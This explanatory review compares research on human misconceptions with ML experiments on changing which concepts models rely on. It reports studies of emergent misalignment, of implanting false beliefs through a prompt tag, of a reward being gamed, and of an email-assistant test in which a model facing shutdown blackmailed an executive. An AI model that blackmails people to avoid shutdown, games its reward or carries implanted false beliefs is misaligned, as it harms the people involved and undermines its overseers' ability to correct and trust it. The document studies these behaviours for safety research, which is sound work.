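The researchers first trained three small models (4 billion to 8 billion weights) until they solved at least 90% of the equations. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception. With enough examples, the models reliably reproduced most of the errors. But they also got worse at equations to which the misconception does not apply, such as those with no bracket to remove, which a real student with the misconception would have no trouble solving.

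The erroneous examples fit the rule "multiply only the first term in a bracket", but they also fit "do algebra badly". Correct solutions to problems where the first rule makes no difference fit that rule but not the second. Adding as few as one correct solution for every four erroneous ones largely restored accuracy on the other equations, while the models still made the intended mistake 90% to 95% of the time. Like the contrasting cases for a refusal model, the added examples show where the concept stops applying. Fine-tuning a model on a better concept would probably require such examples too, or the correction may spread to cases that the model already handles well.

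Oddly, the errors did not spread when the models learned ten misconceptions at once. As the number of examples of each rose from 100 to 800, accuracy on correct solutions increased from 93% to 98%, without any added correct examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish errors from correct reasoning. Another explanation is that this model had the different job of acting as a tutor, who can reproduce a student's mistake and still solve the problem correctly when asked. That is closer to the pretending in Slocum and colleagues' chats, which also did not change the model's ordinary answers.

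The worked steps were essential. When the researchers trained the models on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for some misconceptions less than 1%. The equation in the table shows why. A student who removes the bracket correctly, reaches 2x = 8 and then subtracts 2 instead of dividing by it also gets x = 6. This student has a different misconception, which needs a different remedy. A reward based only on final answers would be the same for both students. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own steps, but a score for the final answer doesn't show which step was wrong.

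## Experiments that change which concepts a model relies on

An overseer who could act on a model's concepts directly would not have to guess at them from its answers, just as a teacher who reads a student's working can see an algebra mistake that the final answer hides. Researchers have tried four ways of acting on concepts directly: making models answer through a list of named concepts, penalising them for relying on the wrong parts of the input, blocking an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, and teaching a model a new word for a concept.

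### Answering through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that splits a model in two. The first part, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have chosen and named. The second part, f, receives only those scores and predicts the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

They tested it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

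*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses "striped chest" and "yellow chest" among its concepts for telling a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that f calculates s = 4 × striped − 3 × yellow and gives "Savannah" a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). In a dim photograph of a Savannah sparrow, g scores "striped" at 0.2 and "yellow" at 0.6, so s is −1, the probability is 27%, and the model answers "Le Conte's". A birdwatcher who can see the stripes can correct the answer without knowing the species, because changing the 0.2 to 1 raises s to 2.2 and the probability to 90%.

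Koh and colleagues also tested whether the design stops a model from relying on the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test.

| Model | Wrong species, original photographs | Wrong species, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% |
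| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concepts helped because many species share each one, so "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds in training. The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half the birds, and on the original photographs their accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than the standard model's. On knee X-rays, the other task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

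The overseer has to know which concepts matter and label the training examples with them. This is practical for birds and knee X-rays because birdwatchers and radiologists already agree on lists of features to look for.

### When a concept score carries something else

A score between 0 and 1 can hold more than a yes or a no. Suppose g gives "striped chest" 0.91 for Savannah sparrows and 0.97 for song sparrows. Both scores mean "striped", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes scores that carry information about other concepts from scores that carry extra information about the answer. In the second case,

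$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where C<sub>i</sub> is the true concept, Ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the model's representation of it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Leakage seems to account for much of the accuracy that bottleneck models achieve on CUB. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is above 70%. The gap is very large, although the true ceiling without leakage may be higher, because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph and a photograph can contain finer evidence than yes-or-no labels.

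The training labels cause part of the problem. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when the relevant part of the bird was not visible. A model can therefore get every concept right by identifying the species first and inferring the concepts from it, although it was designed to do the reverse. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a model to small patches of the image, their accuracy in predicting species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even with this restriction, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head.

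This undermines the corrections too. If the "striped chest" score tracks the head, f has learned to treat it as evidence about the head, and a birdwatcher who changes it after looking at the chest gives f a misleading number. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, but Koh and colleagues had found that replacing predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error of an X-ray model they had trained to prioritize the final answer far above the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces leakage by penalizing how much the scores reveal about the input, and concludes that leakage harms a model's use of concepts far more than its detection of them. An overseer who checks only the accuracy of the concept scores could easily miss the problem.

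If the list omits an important concept, perhaps because nobody has a name for it, a strict bottleneck model can't use it. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage may then be necessary for good accuracy. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the usual order by having a program find recurring features in an image model before naming them. A person can then remove the features that have nothing to do with birds, but still has to trust that each name fits its feature.

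### Penalising the wrong reasons

An overseer may find it easier to say what a model should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let the overseer mark parts of an input as irrelevant, and penalised the model during training if small changes to those parts would change its output. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

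The first term measures wrong answers. In it, y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives that class. In the second term, A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the overseer has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. The third term keeps the weights θ small, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the penalties. The second term can separate two concepts that fit every training label equally well, which the first term can't do.

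Ross and colleagues tested the effect of marking parts of an image as irrelevant, using handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reached on digits without squares. The overseer may not need to mark every example. On a set of small coloured images, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the network from one rule to another, and 50 marked examples (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

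*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same fault in a real scientific task. The researchers trained a network to detect a fungal disease in discs of sugar beet leaf, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy looked suspicious, and it turned out to be identifying diseased leaves from the agar, the nutrient jelly under the discs, which reflected light differently when the leaf was diseased. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers penalised the network for using it.

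| Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by four points on the original images, where the agar was a reliable clue, and raised it by up to 32 points when the agar was no longer reliable. It worked less well on ordinary colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 89% to 87% and the network still used the background to some extent at every setting the researchers tried.

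They also tested the simpler remedy of adding copies of the training images with the misleading part randomised. On pictures of clothing with decoy patches, one altered copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty. So where an overseer can generate contrasting cases this easily, correcting the model's reasons directly may offer no advantage over choosing better examples.

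Neither remedy requires the overseer to name the right concept. After the correction, the sugar beet network could still classify leaves with no visible symptoms, mostly by using wavelengths beyond those in a colour photograph. The overseer had to rule out the agar, but did not have to describe how disease appears at those wavelengths. However, a model may move from one wrong feature to another that the overseer has not marked.

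Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for overseers who can't say which features are irrelevant. They train a model, mark the features it relied on most, train another model that has to avoid those features, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits, the second model did not rely on the grey squares, although some later models used them again.

Choosing what to mark as irrelevant is harder in text. Because A can differ between examples, an overseer could mark "kill" in a question about a Python process and leave it unmarked in a question about poison. But whether a request is harmful often depends on how its words combine, so there may be no single word that an overseer can safely mark.

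### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

In a language model, an overseer can try to mark a concept in the activations instead of in the text. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It finds directions in the space of activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them while the model trains, without changing the training data. If u is such a direction, with length 1, each list of activations h becomes

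$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Whatever the model computes along u no longer affects its output, so training can't reduce the error by relying more on u.

The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. A model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for instance, may praise dictators or recommend crimes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that concept ablation reduced such answers about tenfold in the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. But before ablating concepts in each new model, the overseer has to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and a person has to work out what those features mean.

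Concept ablation did less well in a wider test. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used nine sets of training data that each taught a desired trait and an undesired one together. One set contained reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without learning to behave badly. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods. The uncertainty was large, though, and the researchers were promoting their own rival method. They also chose the best of several versions of the other established methods, but don't mention doing this for concept ablation.

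In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried a similar operation on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the persona directions to remove, Nadaf had the model process identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, and compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

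The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A score for giving bad advice on the training topic fell from 0.90 to 0. This doesn't matter if nobody wants the bad advice, but it suggests that the directions covered the intended lesson as well as the unintended one. An overseer who blocked "alarming words" in a refusal model might similarly damage its ability to recognise real threats.

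Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, separated the two more successfully by penalising features instead of removing them. They compared a model before and after it became misaligned, and kept the features that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the altered model. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, they added a penalty to the ordinary training error:

$$\lambda \,\max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

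Here z<sub>k</sub> is the feature's strength in the model being trained, and z<sub>k</sub><sup>base</sup> is its strength in the original. The penalty applies only if training strengthens the feature. Across six kinds of bad training data, it reduced misalignment by 93%. Performance on the trained task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. With much longer training, however, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features. Blocking the features the overseer has found may therefore only delay the unwanted behaviour, because the model can learn it through others.

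Researchers using any of these methods don't have to name the right concept, because they leave it for training to find, but they do need some way to identify the wrong one. Nadaf needed a description of a reckless speaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not have to choose a concept in advance, but they needed a model that had already gone wrong and a reliable way to recognise its bad answers.

### Giving the model a new word

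Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a concept to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary by giving it an invented word and adjusting only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. They used 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions. Each example paired a response that showed the concept with a question that ended by requesting that kind of response.

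They measured how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

The word closed 95% to 105% of the gap for six of seven simple concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, but only 36% for long answers. The model's other weights are unchanged, so it loses no accuracy when the word is absent, but it also relies on the same concepts by default as before. The method gives people a way to ask for a concept, much as Chi's direct instruction works when a learner already has the right category.

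The overseer needs examples of the concept but doesn't need a name for it. One of the new words meant roughly "an answer that a stronger model would find more probable than the reference answer", which no ordinary English word expresses. The model met this criterion 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A program had selected the training examples by calculating probabilities, but a person would have to sort the examples by judgement for a concept that nobody can name or calculate.

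Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. Some of the replies were sensible, but for a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened the model's responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened the responses of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. A person and a model can therefore mean different things by the same word, so an overseer should test a model's definition of a concept before relying on it.

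If the overseer can describe the concept, definitions can replace the examples. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained a new word on definitions of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Negating the word in a prompt reduced hallucination, and asserting the word increased it.

Researchers have since used new words to influence what models learn from fine-tuning. This work builds on inoculation prompting, in which a developer tells the model to show an unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The instruction may leave the model less to learn from the bad examples, as in the chats where Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) prepared models with new words before fine-tuning them on risky advice. This reduced misalignment but left it well above zero, and an ordinary inoculation prompt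 did better on questions like those in the training data.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) casts doubt on whether such words work by naming the trait. Before fine-tuning, a plain English description of the trait multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by about 55 to 1.2 million. The trained word multiplied them by 2 to 5 in a Qwen model and had no effect in a Gemma model. In a third model, OLMo, the word raised the odds, but so did every other one-word prompt, including "thing". The paper concludes that the protection lies in the fine-tuned model's activations, not in the new word's embedding.

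## Whether the old conception survives correction: reaction times, brain imaging and model activations

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the features behind a model's misbehaviour, longer training brought the misbehaviour back through other features. A correction that changes a learner's answers may have replaced the old conception completely, or only suppressed it, leaving it stored but no longer determining the answer. Kendeou and O'Brien assume that people never simply delete an old idea. If they are right and the same is true of models, a corrected misconception could return in untested situations.

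Correct answers look the same whether or not the old conception survives, so researchers need other evidence. Psychologists have timed people's answers and scanned their brains. AI researchers have damaged models and retrained them, and have looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' activations.

### Slower answers to counterintuitive statements

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten areas, including astronomy, evolution and fractions, and came in sets of four like this one:

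| | True on the naive theory | False on the naive theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientifically true** | Ovens produce heat | Pressure produces heat |
| **Scientifically false** | Coats produce heat | Rain produces heat |

The naive and scientific theories agree about ovens and rain but conflict about pressure and coats. If learning the scientific theory erased the naive one, statements on which the two theories conflict should be no harder to judge than statements on which they agree.

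Students found statements harder when the theories conflict. Averaged over the ten areas, they were right about 63% of these statements, compared with 84% of those on which the theories agree. They also took longer to answer, about 3.8 seconds compared with 3.4. The difference in accuracy appeared in all ten areas. The difference in speed was statistically significant in eight, or nine when the researchers counted only correct answers.

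Shtulman and Valcarcel's journal article followed in 2012. They tested 150 students, who were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten areas, according to Bonar's *science fact or fiction*, a news story from Shtulman's college. The researchers found signs of conflict for 86% of the 50 concepts they tested.

The gap in accuracy is weak evidence that old theories survive correction. In the 2011 data, students got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right and 50% of those about mechanics, no better than guessing. Many had probably never accepted the scientific theory, in which case their errors don't show an old theory surviving correction. The delay on correct answers is better evidence, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

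The 2011 paper also concludes that conflict is stronger for theories people usually revise in adolescence or later (an average delay of 0.51 seconds) than for those they revise in childhood (0.38 seconds). But the times it lists for each area imply a delay of only 0.30 seconds for the theories revised later, so this comparison is unreliable.

### Older adults and scientists

If old theories fade with disuse, people who learned the science decades ago should show less delay. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The delay on conflicting statements averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults. But the older adults were slower overall, and as a share of average response time, the delay was about 10% for the students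 and 12% for the older adults. The conflict apparently doesn't fade over four decades, but there is little reason to think it grows.

Ten of the older adults were science professors. They were more accurate than the others, and their delay averaged 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 for non-professors. Ten scientists were too few to show whether their delay was really shorter. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) adds that the scientists were experts in only some of the ten areas. A physicist, for example, may think about inheritance no more often than an accountant does.

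Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the delay. They had 138 students judge statements about life and matter, such as "bacteria need nutrients", before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial worked like a refutation text, explaining for example that some things you can't see or feel are still matter. The students' judgments on the other topic showed the effect of practice alone.

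Accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the taught topic rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap in accuracy between counterintuitive and intuitive statements shrank from 10 points to 4. The extra time that counterintuitive statements took also fell, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell about as much for the untaught topic. In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements also improved accuracy but not speed. Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people choose the scientific answer but doesn't keep the intuitive one from coming to mind.

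### Other reasons for a slow answer

A delay can also come from how typical an example is, without any old theory behind it. Most people would confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is, because penguins are less typical birds, even though few people ever believed that penguins were not birds. Many of the conflicting statements are also about less typical cases, as when "coral is alive" is compared with "fish are alive". A seven-minute tutorial would not make bacteria a typical example of a living thing, so this explanation also predicts that the delay would remain after the tutorial.

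Some of the statements are also debatable. The researchers count "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists largely of hot gas, which is matter, so a well-informed student could easily hesitate. Bonar reports that students who knew more about an area took longer over its conflicting statements. Holding two theories might well slow people down, but so might noticing that a statement is badly worded.

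Experiments by Potvin and colleagues, which Shtulman and Young describe, control for this better. Adults say that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size. They give the same answer when the wooden ball is large and the lead one small, but they take longer. The materials and the right answer haven't changed, so the delay must be related to size. It could come from a theory that large things sink, or a particular picture could bring to mind one of the small intuitions that diSessa describes.

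Shtulman and Harrington consider the possibility that the conflict involves isolated beliefs instead of theories. They reply that at least four of the five concepts in every area showed the delay. But a large collection of separate intuitions could produce the same pattern, so the reply is not very strong.

A return to the old answer is stronger evidence that the old conception survives. Shtulman and Harrington review studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease, unlike healthy people of the same age, tended to judge, as young children do, that the sun and the wind are alive and that trees are not. The patients did well on equally demanding physical reasoning tasks, so a general decline doesn't explain the result. The disease may have left them unable to suppress a childhood theory they still held. Or they may have lost their knowledge of biology and formed the idea afresh from seeing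 that the sun moves and trees don't.

### What brain scans add

If people suppress a misconception whenever they give the right answer, brain imaging might detect the effort. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby brain cells. Researchers have focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in detecting errors and conflict, and on parts of the frontal lobes involved in self-control.

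Shtulman and Harrington describe an early study by Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein (2007), in which people watched two balls of different sizes fall, either together or with the larger one falling faster. People who correctly judged which displays were natural showed increased activity in the anterior cingulate. Masson and colleagues (2014) found increased activity in the same region when physics experts evaluated electric circuits that look right to a beginner but could not work. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) scanned 25 physicists as they judged naive ideas about science. The physicists were slower and less accurate on these than on matched control ideas, and a network of frontal regions was more active.

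But a brain region that responds to errors might respond to anything a person knows is wrong. A physicist who had completely forgotten the beginner's view of circuits would still notice that a circuit couldn't work.

Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020), in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders*, scanned students' brains while they watched short films of a blood cell moving through a vessel. In some films the vessel narrowed, and the cell either sped up, which is correct, or slowed down, which is the common misconception. In others the vessel kept the same width, and the cell either moved at a steady speed or changed speed for no reason. Twenty students almost always judged the films of narrowing vessels correctly, and 27 almost always got them wrong.

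If correct answers require suppression, the 20 who understood should have shown more activity in regions linked to self-control, but they did not. They also took about 2.5 seconds over every kind of film, with no apparent delay on the misconception. The misconception film did produce more activity in parts of their frontal lobes than the correct film of an ordinary vessel. But so did the film in which the cell changed speed for no reason, a change that no common misconception predicts. This fits the idea that the activity is a response to seeing something wrong.

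Brain imaging studies compare thousands of small regions, some of which will differ by chance. Versteeg and colleagues also say that most earlier studies, including those of Dunbar and Masson, found no significant difference between people with and without the misconception after correcting for this.

The scans of 47 people don't show that the misconception was gone. A study of that size can miss a modest difference, and after dozens of similar films the students may have been answering out of habit. The idea that blood slows down like traffic may also be less entrenched than a belief formed in early childhood. Still, the brain scans support suppression less than they seem to. Slower responses and the return of childlike answers in illness are stronger evidence, though neither is conclusive.

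### Removing a concept from a model and retraining it

A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, so researchers can learn little from its reaction time. They can instead remove a concept from the network and see how easily it returns.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations) by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

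| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 more epochs | 8 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs. The concept tended to reappear in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that already responded to words with similar meanings. These neurons then responded to a mixture of their original concept and the one that had reappeared.

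This is weak evidence that the concept had survived the removal, though it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by deleting a dangerous concept. The retraining data was full of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept again from scratch. The first round of training had lasted only three epochs, so recovering in two is not obviously faster. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more harm than removing the ones chosen for place names, which suggests that most of what that model needed was stored outside the chosen neurons.

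A better test would compare the corrected model with one that never had the concept. If n<sub>old</sub> is the number of examples the corrected model needs to relearn it, and n<sub>new</sub> is the number the other model needs to learn it for the first time, then

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

If the corrected model needs 200 examples and the other model needs 1,000, the savings are 80%, and part of the old concept probably survived correction. If both need 1,000, the savings are zero.

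An older study gives clearer evidence that a network can retain abilities that training has stopped it from using. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they could track closely. They found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over an earlier ability instead of removing it, and that a little further training could bring the ability back.

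Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading clues, such as using the background to tell water birds from land birds. They retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, on a small set of images in which the background was no longer a reliable clue. The classifier then relied much more on the bird, so the rest of the network must already have been computing features of the bird when many of the classifier's answers still depended on the background.

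People in the human studies may keep an old misconception even when they answer correctly, whereas this network still contained the correct concept when it answered wrongly. In such cases, an overseer only has to get the model to use the concept it already has. But the network also still contained the features of the background, and more training on misleading images could presumably make the classifier rely on them again.

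### A model that adopts whatever is in the tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning can implant false beliefs in a model, but each new set of beliefs requires its own round of training. In the most direct recent attempt to switch a model's beliefs, Sutradhar and Roger wanted to train a model once to believe any claim that a tester puts between a pair of tags in its prompt.

They collected more than 10,000 false claims in 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and had a language model write documents that treat each claim as true. In training, every document followed a prompt with its claim in the tag, and the model learned to predict only the document. They added documents about true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant, which the model had to answer as it did before training.

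The test was whether the model would adopt claims it had never seen in training. To pass, an answer had to treat the claim as true without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. An answer that included "the provided facts say" failed, because the model was following an instruction rather than treating the claim as its own knowledge. The belief rate is the share of answers that passed.

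On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims. Each tenfold increase in claims after that added about 0.1, and the rate reached 0.86 with 10,000. On false claims from two public datasets, which are a harder test because they didn't come from the generator that wrote the training claims, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

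The trained model reasoned from a claim in the tag much as a person reasons from something they know. For example, when told that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it "remembered" this and worked out the company's age. On questions that took several steps of reasoning, it used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim did. It did worse on practical tasks such as debugging code, where it mentioned the prompt more often, and on claims about events after its original training data ended.

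A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave less encouraging results. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it went along with about 90% of new ones, but its rate of belief without mentioning the prompt never exceeded 0.2. Most of the time it openly followed the tag. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince because they are better at detecting conflicts between a claim and their existing knowledge.

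The implanted beliefs were also weaker under challenge. In one test, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still held the claim at the end in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on a single claim resisted more often. Giving in does not necessarily show good judgement, because the objections contained no evidence.

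### Looking for doubt in the activations

Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether a model represents an implanted claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger used a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates which words the activations in the middle of a network make the model more likely to write, including words it never writes.

Let h<sub>l</sub> be the list of activations at layer l, and h<sub>final</sub> the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The lens fits a matrix J<sub>l</sub> that approximates how a small change in one affects the other, and then applies the model's own last step, a rescaling followed by a matrix U that gives every word a score:

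$$J_l \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}, \qquad \text{word scores} = U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words at each point were on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They averaged this count over the middle layers to get what they call the falsity readout, which can range from 0 to 10. The table shows the readout just after the model read the claim in the tag.

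| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations differed clearly between false claims and true ones. In the model trained to believe the tag, this difference had almost vanished. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the model does not internally treat the claim as false.

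Another explanation is that the model still represents the claim as doubtful, and training only stopped it from producing words of doubt. An editing step had deleted hedges and any hint of the truth from the training documents, so they never questioned the claim in the tag. A model trained on them would be expected to stop preparing words like "wrong" after the tag, whatever else it represents about the claim. The training also lowered the readout for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34. To check whether fine-tuning had made their lens inaccurate, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. This rules out that measurement error, but not the possibility that the model had only become less inclined to express doubt.

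The readout also poorly predicted how firmly the model held a particular claim. Across 80 claims, its correlation with whether the trained model kept the claim when challenged was close to zero (0.03). If a low readout meant deep belief, the model should have been most likely to keep the claims with the lowest readouts.

### When training targets the measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. The model received a reward of 1 for acting as if the claim were true without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose, and in some tests it came close to that of models trained on a single claim. The share of claims that survived the two objections rose from 47% to 55%.

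This reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, and the researchers warn that this overlap makes the results harder to trust. The model may have learned to believe the claim or learned not to mention where it came from, and either would earn the full reward. The measure can be badly misleading. In an early run with too high a learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

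The lens was not part of the reward, which makes it a more independent check. In the model trained with reinforcement learning, claims with a higher falsity readout were less likely to survive the objections (a correlation of −0.37), so the readout carried some information about that model's beliefs. It would become less trustworthy if developers trained models to lower it.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried the method on the kind of test it was meant for, a scenario in which the larger model worked as an email assistant, learned that an executive was about to shut it down, and could blackmail him. When the tag included the claim that the mailbox was a real company account, the model used blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the claim could do little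 to reduce suspicion.

### Telling replacement from suppression

The tag experiment is a clear case of coexistence. The researchers chose their training settings so that the model would keep its original beliefs when the tag was absent. The same weights therefore contain both the true belief and a readiness to accept the false one, and the prompt determines which the model uses. Yet when the false claim was in the tag, the lens showed almost no sign of doubt. A developer who read only those activations could wrongly conclude that the false belief had replaced the true one, even though removing one line of the prompt would bring the true one back.

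People show signs of conflict, but these may not come from a stored misconception. Shtulman and Harrington point out that everyday talk of sunsets and warm coats also supports the old ideas, so someone who had completely lost a childhood theory might soon form it again. Experimenters can compare a model with a copy trained without exposure to a particular misconception, which is impossible with people.

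Suppression would be the better explanation if the old answer came back without being taught again, for example when a researcher changed the prompt, gave the model less room to reason, damaged a small part of the network or trained it on something unrelated. Researchers would need to compare each result with that of a copy that never held the misconception, because a model that is damaged or has less room to reason makes more mistakes of every kind. It would also suggest suppression if relearning the misconception took much less training than learning it for the first time. Further evidence would be a direction in the activations that, when strengthened, brings back the old answers to many related questions but has no similar effect in the comparison copy.

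Replacement is harder to establish, because a researcher can never try every prompt or every kind of further training. The best evidence would be a corrected model that behaved like the comparison copy in all these tests, including how quickly it learned the misconception. None of the experiments on people or models has come close to meeting this standard.

Some trace of the old conception should remain after a successful correction. A physics teacher who no longer believes that motion needs a force still has to know that students believe it. Similarly, a model with a sound concept of harm should be able to explain why a crude filter would refuse a question about killing a computer process. A probe might find the crude concept in that model's activations, but this would be a concern only if the concept still affected which requests the model refused.

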